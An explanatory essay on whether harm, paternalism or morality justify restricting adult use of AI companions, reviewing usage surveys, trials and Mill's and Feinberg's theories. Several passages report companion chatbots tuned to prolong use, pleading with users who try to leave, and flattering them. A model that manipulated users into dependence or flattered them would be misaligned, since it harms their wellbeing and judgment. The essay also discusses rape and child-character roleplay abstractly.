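# Harm or morality as the ground for restricting AI companions

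## AI companions and the possible grounds for restricting them

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs, or a person uses, for a continuing personal relationship, whether friendly, romantic or sexual. The user writes or speaks, and a large language model (a program trained on a vast amount of human writing to predict the next word) replies in the voice of a character. The character has a name and a personality, and often a face and a backstory. The conversation can continue for years.

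Legislators have begun to regulate AI companions, mostly to protect children. But an adult who acts out a scene with a chatbot alone at home appears to be doing something that concerns nobody else, so anyone who wants to stop it, whether a government or the company that runs the chatbot, needs a reason. They might argue that the practice harms other people, harms the user, offends, is immoral, makes for a bad life, or helps to keep women unequal to men. Someone who calls a certain kind of roleplay "harmful" may mean any of these, and the kind of rule that could follow depends on which one they mean.

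### Dedicated apps and general assistants

Some companies sell companionship itself. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, report 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. Muldoon and Mullally (2025), in *Me, myself and AI*, put the English-language apps at 68 million monthly users and 16 million daily users in October 2025, though people who use several apps are counted more than once. The products vary widely. Replika gives each user one companion, an animated figure in a room that the user furnishes. Character.AI offers about 18 million characters that its users have written, mostly for other users to talk to.

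Much AI companionship, though, happens on general assistants. Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes for *The Rise of AI Companions*. In the previous six months, 83% of them had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. On general assistants, users supply whatever character the chatbot has. In the survey, 19% had given their chatbot a name, 16% a gender, and 28% instructions on how to treat them, while 55% had customised nothing. The balance may differ for romance, since Muldoon and Mullally note that people who use companions romantically often pay for a premium service.

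The overlap makes the category hard to define in a rule. Andrew McStay, a media scholar at Bangor University, examines the British government's plan to keep "intimate functionalities" from under-18s in *Intimate Functionality* (2026). A narrow definition based on sexual roleplay misses the assistant that a teenager treats as a confidant. A broad one has to define warmth and emotional support in a statute, and a well-funded developer can then argue that its product falls just outside the definition. Any rule for adults would have the same problem.

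### How a chatbot becomes a companion

An AI companion starts with a persona. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes how creators make one on Character.AI. They must enter a name and a greeting, and may add a description and a longer definition. The platform feeds all of this text to the language model, which then continues the conversation in character.

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the company's software typically saves facts and past exchanges. When the user writes again, the software gives the model the relevant ones along with the persona. This lets a companion ask on Thursday about Tuesday's job interview. Replika also shows the user a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought between conversations. Rauh and colleagues judged that some entries steered users towards certain topics and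 encouraged them to disclose more about themselves.

Developers can also tune the model, through further training or standing instructions, to give affectionate, agreeable or flirtatious replies and to prolong sessions. The interface can encourage intimacy and continued use too. Linky, Paradot and Replika, three of the five popular apps that Rauh and colleagues examined, score the "relationship" in levels, and higher levels unlock features such as more intimacy. When the researchers typed that they meant to unsubscribe and delete the app, most of the apps replied with expressions of sadness or asked them to justify the decision. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" These were single messages to new accounts, so they show that the behaviour occurs in ordinary use but not how often.

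Sex is also part of the business model. Muldoon and Mullally describe companies that let anyone chat for free but reserve intimate conversation for subscribers. Replika said in 2023 that about 60% of its 500,000 paying users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, give two reasons why regulators cannot separate human likeness from companionship and regulate only the human likeness. Users buy a companion for its human likeness, and much of that likeness comes from fluent language, which developers do not fully control. They add that both benefits and harms presumably increase with human likeness.

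### How many people use them, and for what

Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that about half of American adults use AI chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. Estimates of romantic use vary widely. Gizmodo reported a survey of 2,000 Americans under 40 in which 1% said they had an AI companion. The Independent's *Nearly a third of Americans have had a ‘romantic relationship’* reported a figure of 28%, from a survey by a counselling firm.

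Most of the spread probably comes from differences in the survey questions. Rainie and Husser count 27% of online American adults as companion users, but this includes anyone who used a chatbot for amusement, as 66% of the group had. Only 9% of the group had used AI for romantic chat, and 9% for sexual chat or roleplay (11% of the men and 5% of the women). Each of these uses therefore involves about 2.4% of online adults, and the two together involve less than 5%, even if nobody did both.

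Young adults report more use of AI companions. Muldoon and Mullally surveyed 1,160 British adults aged 18 to 24, of whom 79% had tried a companion and 9% had ever had an intimate, romantic or sexual conversation with one. The highest figures from a detailed study come from *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed Americans aged 18 to 30 with a human partner. It found that 15% regularly used an AI romantic companion and 13% often roleplayed romantically or sexually with one. These figures call for some caution because the publishers, the Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, exist partly to promote marriage, though the Institute for Family Studies is also responsible for the 1% figure. The report also cites a Gallup survey in which 10% of Americans aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. Together,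 the surveys suggest that a few per cent of adults use AI for romance or sex, and perhaps one in ten of those under 30.

Teenagers commonly use AI companions, but rarely for romance. McStay and Vian Bakir screened 1,279 British teenagers in 2025 and found that 79% had used an AI companion, defined broadly enough to include ChatGPT. They then surveyed the 1,009 users, aged 13 to 18. Advice was the most common reason for use, and romance and sex came last at around 5%. According to Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026), 52% had confided something serious to a companion at least once, and 7% thought AI was replacing some of their friendships. In the United States, a survey by the children's charity Common Sense Media, presented by Robb, found that 72% of 1,060 teenagers had used companions and 33% used them for social interaction and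 relationships. The share is lower when young people are asked whether they *have* a companion. Gallup put it at 33% among more than 16,000 young people around the world, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

None of these surveys describes what people act out. Kieserman and colleagues came closer by collecting 5.76 million character descriptions from Character.AI and coding 2,468 of them, comprising the most popular and a random sample. Among the popular characters, 63% offered the user an intimate relationship, and 22% involved violence or abuse, more often by the character against the user than the other way round. Of the popular descriptions that gave a gender, 87% included at least one man, which does not fit the usual picture of the AI girlfriend. The descriptions show what creators wanted, but the conversations that followed may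 have been different.

### What a restriction can be

The heaviest restriction is a criminal ban on use, which makes it an offence for an adult to talk with an AI companion. A ban on sale punishes the company rather than the user, so someone who runs a freely available model on a home computer breaks no law. Age assurance, which means any method of estimating or verifying that a user is an adult, keeps the product on the market for adults. Users lose some anonymity, which matters more for sexual roleplay than for most things people do online.

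Other measures change the product without restricting its subject matter. A design duty requires or forbids certain ways of building the companion. Muldoon and Mullally, for instance, want regulators to ban manipulative features that make money from emotional dependence and to require a set response when a user mentions self-harm. A disclosure duty only requires the company to tell the user something. New York's companion law, for example, requires recurring reminders that the user is talking to a program that cannot feel.

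Finally, a company can restrict a companion without any law, by training the model to decline certain scenes or by filtering its output. Kieserman and colleagues found some Character.AI users complaining that the filter now blocked kissing and cuddling, while others posted screenshots of explicit scenes that had got past it. A company can also relax its own rules. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would do so for adults who want erotica.

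These measures restrict liberty to very different degrees, so a reason too weak to justify a prison sentence may still justify an on-screen reminder.

### The grounds

The standard list of reasons comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who asked what a state may make criminal in his four-volume *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1984–88). If a principle on the list is sound, the kind of consideration it identifies always counts in favour of a prohibition, though other considerations may outweigh it.

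The first ground is harm to others. John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to other people, a rule now known as the harm principle. Feinberg defined harm more narrowly, as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs that person. A baker who loses customers to a better baker is not harmed in this sense, because nobody has wronged him.

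Under the offence principle, the state may also prevent serious offence to others, such as disgust or shame, when they cannot easily avoid it.

Paternalism is restriction for the good of the person restricted. Soft paternalism protects people from choices that are not truly voluntary, such as those made because of ignorance, compulsion or deceit. Hard paternalism protects them from choices that are fully voluntary.

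Legal moralism is the view that the immorality of an act is in itself a reason for the law to forbid it. It gives the law a reason to forbid more than harmful acts only if harmless wrongdoing exists, meaning acts that are morally wrong but harm nobody.

Feinberg accepted the harm principle, the offence principle and soft paternalism, which he thought was hardly paternalism at all. He rejected hard paternalism and legal moralism.

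Two further grounds, perfectionism and equality, do not fit neatly into his scheme. Perfectionism is the view that the state may promote good ways of living and discourage bad ones. It differs from moralism because a life can be shallow or wasted without any wrongdoing. The argument from equality is that the state may restrict a practice that helps keep women subordinate to men. This complaint concerns the standing of women as a group. It could be called harm to others, though there may be no particular woman who can show that she was injured.

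### Five cases

Some uses meet one of these grounds for restriction but not another. In each case below, the user is an adult, acts in private and shows the conversation to nobody. Sexual roleplay means an exchange in which the user and chatbot act out a sexual scene in words, voice or images.

1. An adult engages in consensual erotic roleplay with an adult character.
2. An adult simulates a rape in roleplay with an adult character.
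3. An adult engages in sexual roleplay, in text only, with a childlike character. The character copies no real child.
4. An adult models a companion on a real former partner, who has not consented.
5. A lonely adult spends hours every day with a companion that the company has tuned to prolong use. Nothing sexual need occur.

Case 1 is the baseline. Any ground for condemning it also applies to nearly all sexual use of companions. Case 2 changes only the story, since nobody outside the fiction refuses anything. Case 3 also has no victim present, but people condemn it far more strongly. It is limited to text to set aside the separate problems that realistic images raise.

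Case 4 involves a living person besides the user. Making a companion based on that person takes little skill, because the apps let users set a character's appearance, age and background, and Character.AI hosts characters based on celebrities. Muldoon and Mullally describe "grief bots", which developers build from a dead person's messages and social media posts. The same method works for living people.

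In case 5 the company's conduct matters as much as the user's. Such users are a minority. In Muldoon and Mullally's survey, about nine in ten spent half an hour a day or less with a companion, although 17% said they sometimes felt dependent on one and used it more than they would like. According to Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the full report on Rainie and Husser's survey, 27% of companion users said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, and 24% would miss it a lot if they couldn't discuss personal matters with it anymore. Teo and colleagues point out that some users become vulnerable only through the relationship itself, over months of conversation, so neither the company nor a regulator could have identified them at the start.

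## The harm principle and harm to other people

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that preventing "harm to others" is the only reason that justifies coercing an adult. In his view, society may argue or plead with someone because an act would make him happier or better off, physically or morally, or because others think it wise or right, but may not compel him for those reasons. Mill applied the rule to public opinion as well as law, so neighbours may avoid a man whose private habits they despise and warn their friends about him, but may not set out to make his life miserable.

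In cases 1, 2 and 3, the user is alone with a program. Anyone who accepts Mill's principle and still wants a restriction must therefore find someone else the roleplay hurts, perhaps much later. In case 4, the former partner is an obvious candidate.

### What counts as harm

Almost everything people do affects somebody. A neighbour who learns about the simulated rape in case 2 may feel sick about it for days. If harm included every unwelcome effect, the principle would permit a law against anything that enough people disliked. The philosopher C. L. Ten illustrates the problem in *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, on the Victorian Web. If every unfulfilled desire counts as harm, a believer who wants others to give up some private practice is harmed when they continue it. Mill refused to weigh the two sides' feelings equally. He compared the offended person to a thief who wants a purse,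 and the person giving offence to the owner who wants to keep it.

Feinberg's narrower definition in *Harm to Others* (1984) avoids this problem by counting something as harm only if it both sets back a person's interest and violates their rights. An interest is something a person has a stake in, such as health, property, reputation or privacy. In a separate essay, Feinberg noted that bad luck can defeat an interest but only human beings can "invade" one.

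The neighbour's disgust does not meet this definition. It is unpleasant, but it passes and leaves the neighbour's health, property and privacy as they were. Even if it made the neighbour ill, the user would have violated no right by doing something at home. Disapproval is even further from harm, since people can disapprove of things they have no stake in.

Bad character is a harder case for the harm principle. Suppose that simulating rape makes the user more callous. Feinberg discussed such changes as "moral harm" and held that people who become worse are harmed only if they had an interest in being good. Even then, the harm is to the user, and other people are harmed only if the user treats them badly. Mill considered cruelty and the love of domineering vices that deserve condemnation, as do the acts they lead to. So a friend who learns about case 2 may be appalled and say so, but Mill reserved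 punishment for what people do to others.

He reasons the same way about families. If a man ruins himself through extravagance and cannot support his children, the law may punish him for failing them, and it would have just as much reason to if he had lost the money in a prudent investment. Likewise, if the user in case 5 neglects a child, the state can act on the neglect, whatever caused it.

### How likely and how bad

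Mill held that harm to others is necessary to justify coercion but not sufficient. For example, people who pass a competitive examination set back the interests of those who fail, but this does not justify legal intervention. Feinberg agreed that harm is not always sufficient, but he did not consider it necessary, because he also accepted the offence principle.

Most arguments about AI companions concern possible harm. Mill accepted "a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public, as a reason to interfere. He did not accept "constructive injury", his term for the diffuse loss to society when someone lives badly without breaching a duty or hurting anyone in particular. Feinberg proposed a sliding scale, on which the more serious a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before the state may act, and the more valuable the conduct is, the more risk society should tolerate.

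Suppose that of every 1,000 people who simulate rape with a chatbot, 10 would commit a sexual assault in a given year without the roleplay, and 11 would with it. A ban that everyone obeyed would prevent one sexual assault a year for every 1,000 users, and would restrict 989 people who would not have assaulted anyone that year. Reasonable people will disagree about whether that justifies a ban. Alcohol probably causes more harm, and few countries ban it. But if the roleplay makes no difference, or lowers the number to 9, the harm principle gives no reason for the ban.

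Mill also considered measures short of a ban. He thought the state could forbid the sale of poison if people used it only for murder, but since poison has innocent uses, he preferred a warning label and a register of buyers. He opposed punishing ordinary drunkenness, but would have let the law penalise drinking by a person already convicted of violence while drunk. A similar rule would suit case 2 well, because a court could bar a convicted sex offender from violent roleplay without restricting anyone else. Mill's register would be a poor fit, because a list of people's sexual fantasies would put them at risk of blackmail.

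### A companion modelled on a real person

Harm is direct when the act itself injures somebody, and remote when the injury depends on a later choice by the user or someone else. Rivers (2026) makes much the same distinction in *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars*, an Oxford thesis partly about sex robots. An adult who makes a child watch sex with a robot harms the child directly, whereas one who uses the robot alone could harm others only indirectly.

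In case 4, whether the former partner suffers direct harm depends mostly on what the user puts into the companion. To make the character convincing, the user might upload years of private messages that the former partner meant only for the user, giving a company a copy. That sets back the former partner's interest in privacy and betrays a confidence, even if the roleplay never turns sexual.

Realistic sexual images are worse. The user can share the files or a hacker can steal them, and most people have a strong interest in deciding who sees them naked. The former partner bears the risk of exposure without agreeing to it. It is much harder to find a setback to the former partner's interests if the user typed in only a first name and a few remembered habits. People have always had fantasies about their former partners, and a text conversation that stays private is not very different.

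The former partner may never find out. Ten notes that a classical utilitarian, for whom only experiences matter, would then see no harm. Feinberg disagreed with that view of harm, and even argued that some acts harm people after their death. On his account, someone who secretly reads another person's letters harms that person even if they never learn of it. This seems right about letters, and uploading them to a chatbot seems no different.

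### Does simulated violence lead to real violence?

In case 2, the supposed harm is remote. A user who rehearses a rape might later commit one, or at least become more willing to pressure a partner. The closest large body of research is on pornography.

Psychologists who expect an effect often appeal to sexual scripts, the expectations about who does what in sex that people learn from others and the media. *Moderating Effects on the Link between Violent Pornography and Sexual Aggression* gives a typical account, in which pornography often shows women enjoying aggression and some young people watch it to learn how to behave, so they may come to see coercion as legitimate.

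Ferguson and Hartley (2020), in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, tested this with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They included laboratory experiments, surveys and comparisons of whole populations, more than 50 studies according to Hartley's university (UTSA, 2020). They found no good evidence that nonviolent pornography is associated with sexual aggression, and a weak correlation for violent pornography. The evidence was particularly weak in longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, and better-conducted studies tended to find less evidence of a link.

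By contrast, Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Pornography Consumption and Actual Acts of Sexual Aggression*, pooled 22 studies from seven countries and found an association. *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression*, a review that compares the two analyses, describes their correlation as small and positive. It was stronger for verbal than for physical aggression, and stronger in one-off surveys than in longitudinal studies. Malamuth, Addison and Koss (2000), in *Pornography and sexual aggression*, had earlier found reliable associations, particularly for violent pornography and for men already at high risk of aggression. Both sides find that any link is small and that it shrinks when researchers follow people over time.

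Newer surveys are consistent with this. For *The relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men*, the Australian Institute of Criminology asked almost 2,000 heterosexual men about their viewing and about any sexual violence they had committed in the past year. Men who more often sought out violent pornography were slightly more likely to report violence, but viewing pornography in general made no significant difference. Among the male college students in *The Mediating Role of Rape Myths*, frequent use of pornography with human performers did not significantly predict sexual aggression. It did among the women, but the statistical model accounted for only 1.2% of the variation in their aggression.

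Evidence of harm also depends on what researchers count as aggression. In *From Pornography Consumption to Sexually Violent Practices*, people who had used more pornography were more likely to have carried out violent sexual practices (a regression coefficient of 0.60) and to have experienced them (0.13). But research in this field often does not distinguish rough sex that both partners wanted from assault, and only assault is harm in Feinberg's sense.

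Even a solid correlation might come from a selection effect, which occurs when the people who choose an activity already differ from those who don't. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men, 100 are hostile to women. Each year 10% of the hostile men commit an assault, as do 1% of the others. Half of the hostile men and a tenth of the others seek out violent roleplay, which changes nobody's behaviour. About 4.2% of users would commit an assault each year, compared with about 1.5% of non-users. Survey data would therefore show users to be nearly three times as likely to commit an assault, but banning the roleplay would prevent no assaults.

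Ferguson and Hartley concluded that the research on violent pornography cannot distinguish selection, in which people already prone to aggression seek out the material, from socialisation, in which the material changes people. This distinction is central to applying the harm principle, which permits coercion only to *prevent* harm. A correlation produced entirely by selection might help the police decide whom to watch, but it gives no reason to take the material away.

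It isn't obvious how the findings carry over to chatbots. The user of a companion writes half of the scene instead of watching it, and so could learn a script more thoroughly. The user also chooses the scene in more detail, so selection should be at least as strong. And in the violent scenarios that Kieserman and colleagues found on Character.AI, the user is more often the victim than the aggressor, so a theory about men learning to coerce women explains little about those users.

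### From companions to people

A few studies look directly at whether how people deal with machines affects how they treat each other. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is the cleanest experiment on a companion app. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. This removes the selection effect, because participants don't choose their group. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. The Replika users reported more desire for company than the word-game group after one and two weeks, but the difference had gone by the end.

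Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported larger effects, mostly good, on their dealings with family and friends. The correlation was 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both measures are people's own impressions, and selection could explain the correlation. The study also provides little evidence about case 2, because participants chatted about whatever they liked and nobody asked them to act out cruelty.

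Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, with 981 people over four weeks. They varied whether participants typed or spoke and whether the conversations were personal, and found that these conditions did not significantly affect how much participants socialised with real people. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show how much they would have socialised without one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes this gap and cites a six-week study in which users came to feel more connected to their university. It calls the evidence for such benefits tentative.

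Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, found little evidence that people who insult voice assistants go on to treat human beings the same way. In one study they describe, people were far more abusive to an early chatbot than they are to each other, apparently because they knew that their words hurt nobody. In another, people who abused robots were also more abusive in their ordinary tweets, which the researchers attributed to antisocial tendencies that these people already had. Lima and Morisseau want experiments that compare how people treat humans and machines, and longitudinal studies to see whether aggression towards a machine later turns up in dealings with people. Without that work, there is too little evidence to say confidently whether abusing machines makes people more abusive to each other.

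Two findings give the worry about spillover more support, though neither involves simulated violence. PsyPost reported five experiments on machines that seem to have feelings. The first, with 195 people in two groups, tested whether seeing social and emotional abilities in a robot makes people more willing to mistreat human employees. Guingrich and Graziano summarise a result from this line of research in which people who had watched a robot dance were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than people who had watched one move objects. The proposed explanation is that humanlike machines lower people's idea of what a human being is. If so, the effect comes from how humanlike the companion is, and the users in cases 1 and 2 are equally exposed to it.

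The other finding concerns flattery. *Sycophantic AI tells users they’re right 49% more than humans do* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a Stanford study of how chatbots respond to people's accounts of their own behaviour. *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (Semafor, 2026) reports that people who had talked to a flattering chatbot were less likely to apologise or try to make amends. Being less willing to apologise is a small harm, if it is one, but it could affect many people. It also points to a different remedy, a rule against excessive flattery, which would restrict how companies tune their products but leave adults free to act out whatever they like.

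### Simulation as a safe outlet

Some people claim the opposite, that simulation gives dangerous desires a harmless outlet. According to Rivers, the roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested in 2014 that childlike robots might treat people with a sexual interest in children, much as methadone treats heroin addiction. The philosopher Robert Sparrow replied that the idea has no empirical basis and that nobody could feasibly collect the data. In any case, the analogy could support a trial by doctors but not open sale, because clinics supply methadone to patients under supervision.

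The best evidence for an outlet effect comes from the population studies in Ferguson and Hartley's review, which suggest that sexual aggression falls as pornography becomes more available. But policing, drinking habits and the number of young men may all have changed over the same years. National figures also cannot show whether the men who watched more pornography were the ones who would otherwise have committed assaults. The figures are still evidence against a large harmful effect, which should have produced some rise in assaults as pornography spread to nearly every phone. But assaults could fall overall even if pornography made a few high-risk men slightly more likely to commit them.

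Scholars who accept that the evidence is this uncertain still disagree about what the law should do. Rivers sets aside harm-based arguments for banning simulated sexual violence and looks for another ground. In *Regulated or Not, Here I Come*, a New Zealand law dissertation, Atkinson (2020) found no case for criminalising ordinary sex robots but several plausible grounds for criminalising childlike ones and those built for simulating rape. Some of these grounds are moral, but part of the disagreement is about how much risk justifies a restriction. On Feinberg's scale, harm to a child is so grave that even a small probability counts, and few people see much value in case 3 to weigh against it. Applying the scale still requires some positive reason to think the risk exists, and the present evidence barely provides one for text roleplay.

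### Can the principle decide anything?

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (1999) that the principle had lost its force through its own success. Campaigners against pornography, prostitution, drinking and disorder in American cities had once called these things immoral, but they learned to call them harmful instead, often with some evidence. Once both sides in a dispute claim to be preventing harm, the principle no longer rules anything out, and it offers no method for weighing one harm against another. Opponents of AI companions can likewise claim harm by saying that these products lower birth rates, coarsen manners and leave fewer people available to date.

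Other philosophers think the problem lies in the concept of harm. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, call it a scope problem, because a definition has to be narrow enough to protect liberty but broad enough to include things that plainly are harms. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, considered several definitions and concluded that none yields a plausible harm principle.

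Part of the reply is that harm is easier to claim than to prove. The popular claim that nonviolent pornography causes harm, for example, has fared poorly in research. Feinberg's second condition excludes more claims. If an adult prefers a companion to dating, the people who would have liked a date may be worse off, but the adult owed them nothing and has not wronged them. Mill addressed a similar argument from a temperance campaigner, who said that the trade in strong drink violated his "social rights" by weakening the society around him. Mill answered that such a right would entitle everyone to perfect behaviour from everyone else and could justify any violation of liberty.

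This answers only half of Harcourt's objection. Deciding whether someone has been wronged requires a theory of what people owe each other, which the harm principle does not contain. And when the harm is real, as with the uploaded letters in case 4, someone still has to weigh it against the user's freedom. The principle is useful for rejecting bad arguments for restriction, but it does not determine how many assaults a ban would have to prevent to be justified.

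### Wrongs that harm nobody

Another objection is that the harm principle fails to cover some of the worst things people do. In *The Wrongness of Rape* (2000), the legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute imagined a rape of an unconscious person who suffers no injury, never learns of it and feels no after-effects. They argued that the rape does no harm but is still a grave wrong, because the rapist uses a person as a mere thing. Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) gives the example of a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets and leaves no trace. You have lost nothing, but he had no right to be there. Ripstein concluded that the law should protect each person's independence, meaning their authority over their own body and property, whether or not an intrusion harms them.

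A follower of Feinberg can reply that both examples do involve harm. People have an interest in controlling who touches their bodies and who enters their homes, and the intruder sets back that interest even if they never find out. Gardner and Shute instead kept the harm principle in a looser form. They said the principle is satisfied if people would suffer harm were such acts *permitted* by law, since everyone would then have to live with the possibility of them.

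Neither argument covers cases 1 to 3 on its own, because each begins with a person whose rights someone has violated. Rivers applies the main theories of legal rights to simulated sexual violence and finds no such person. On one theory, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty, including the power to waive it. On the other, a right exists when someone's well-being is reason enough to impose a duty. If only the user is involved, no other human being has that control or has well-being at stake. An opponent could still use Gardner and Shute's looser version, but would have to show that merely permitting people to simulate rape makes people's lives worse. Whether simulation could be wrong in itself, with no victim, is a question for the moralist.

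Ripstein's view could matter a great deal for case 4. If a person's face and manner belong to them as their bed does, then a user who builds a companion from them commits a kind of trespass, even if the use is private and no one suffers. But people have never had complete authority over how others picture them, and novelists and caricaturists depend on that. The comparison with the bed seems to fit a realistic moving image of someone's body better than it fits a character in a text conversation, which seems closer to a character in a novel.

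### AI systems as possible victims

All of this assumes that the chatbot is not one of the "others" in Mill's phrase. If it were, cases 2 and 3 might have a victim. The chatbot would be a victim only if it had interests, meaning that things could go well or badly for it, and if the roleplay set those interests back and wronged it.

Most writers on sex robots assume that present systems have no interests of this kind. Rivers argues that some robots should have legal rights, but presumes that they cannot feel pleasure or pain and bases the argument on the position of women and girls. People's impressions are a poor guide to whether a system has such interests. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of someone mistreating a spider-like, two-legged or humanoid robot, and found that whether viewers extended moral consideration to the robot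 depended on how human it looked. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, even the control group attributed mental states to their word games. Attached users can be more cautious. One Replika user in *Digital Companionship* (2025) backed up the companion's chats every month out of a sense of duty, but users in that study generally did not regard their companions as conscious.

Even if some model does have interests, the character's distress in case 2 would not show that the model was suffering, any more than a victim's lines in a novel show that the novelist is. The character's eager consent in case 1 would be equally weak evidence that the model was content, because both responses come from the company training the model to play along. If AI systems can suffer harm, then, the harm may have little to do with whether the scene is violent. Case 1 would also need to be justified, and so would much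 of the ordinary work that people give to chatbots.

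## Harm to the adult user, consent and paternalism

In case 5, the user is the person most likely to suffer. Mill's principle does not allow anyone to coerce the user for that reason. A restriction would have to rest on paternalism or on a wrong the company does to its customer. Either argument needs evidence that companions can leave people worse off.

Feinberg defines harm as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them, and doing what someone has knowingly agreed to does not wrong them. So when a restriction aims to protect people from their own choices, "harm" can mean only a setback to their interests. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) measures that setback against both a world without the companion and a world in which its makers had designed it more responsibly. The two comparisons can give different results. A lonely man may be better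 off with his companion than with nobody to talk to, but worse off than he would be with one that didn't keep him up at night. The first comparison is relevant to deciding whether to ban companions, and the second to deciding how to regulate their design.

### What the trials found

Talking to a companion can relieve loneliness for a while. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among the 54 people who knowingly talked to a chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among the 46 who talked to a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The groups were small because about half the recruits failed a comprehension check. In another experiment, with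 1,381 people, a caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and an unemotional assistant reduced it by 2.1. The companion seems to have helped more mostly because it made people feel heard.

The same researchers then had 314 people chat for 15 minutes every day for a week, while 362 others only rated their loneliness. A session lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average. But from day to day, loneliness declined at about the same rate in both groups, so the relief apparently did not build up.

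*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They used a "steering vector", a pattern they could add to the model's internal activity to make it act more eager for a relationship, or subtract to make it more distant. They randomly assigned each person to one version and to discussing either personal matters or British politics.

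At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Attachment followed the opposite pattern. Users of the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Yet the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health or on social health, which covered loneliness and social connection. People who discussed personal matters ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, apparently because the political conversations improved it while the personal ones had no effect.

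Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction, in which people come to want something more while liking it less. They found that pattern in 23% of participants. Ordinary fluctuations in people's ratings would produce some of these cases, so the difference between the randomised groups is more informative. The pattern was more common among people assigned to discuss personal matters with a warm version than among those assigned to discuss politics with a cold one, by about one person in every 11.

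In their four-week trial of 981 people, run jointly by OpenAI and MIT, Fang and colleagues also measured loneliness, compulsive use and emotional dependence on ChatGPT. People who used it longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to use it, and someone having a bad month may well talk to a chatbot more. OpenAI's paper on the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the preregistered questions concerned voice and topic, which the researchers did assign at random. Voice and topic had small, mixed effects. For a given amount of use, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent.

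Average loneliness fell a little over the four weeks, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the drop. Guingrich and Graziano did have such a group and found no such benefit.

None of these trials tested use as heavy as that in case 5. Participants in the OpenAI trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Someone who attended every session of Kirk and colleagues' trial talked for at most three and a half hours over the month, which the user in case 5 may do in a day. Researchers could hardly assign lonely people to spend hours a day with a product they suspect is harmful, so evidence about heavy use will probably have to come from observational studies.

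### Longer use and romantic use

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots intensively tended to keep doing so, and those who were more engaged at the second survey had slightly lower well-being, after adjusting for their well-being at the start. Less time spent with other people in person accounted for most of this link. But the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether using the chatbot reduced people's time with friends or filled the time after they had lost touch with friends. The heaviest users were also less likely to answer the second survey.

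Other observational studies face the same problem. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Users with smaller social networks used companions more, but the study could not show which came first. It labelled one of the two groups with the most problematic use "fulfilled dependent users", which suggests that dependence and contentment can go together. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared what people wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first mentioned using a companion. Afterwards they wrote more about other people, but also expressed more loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Some of them may have turned to a companion because their lives were already getting worse.

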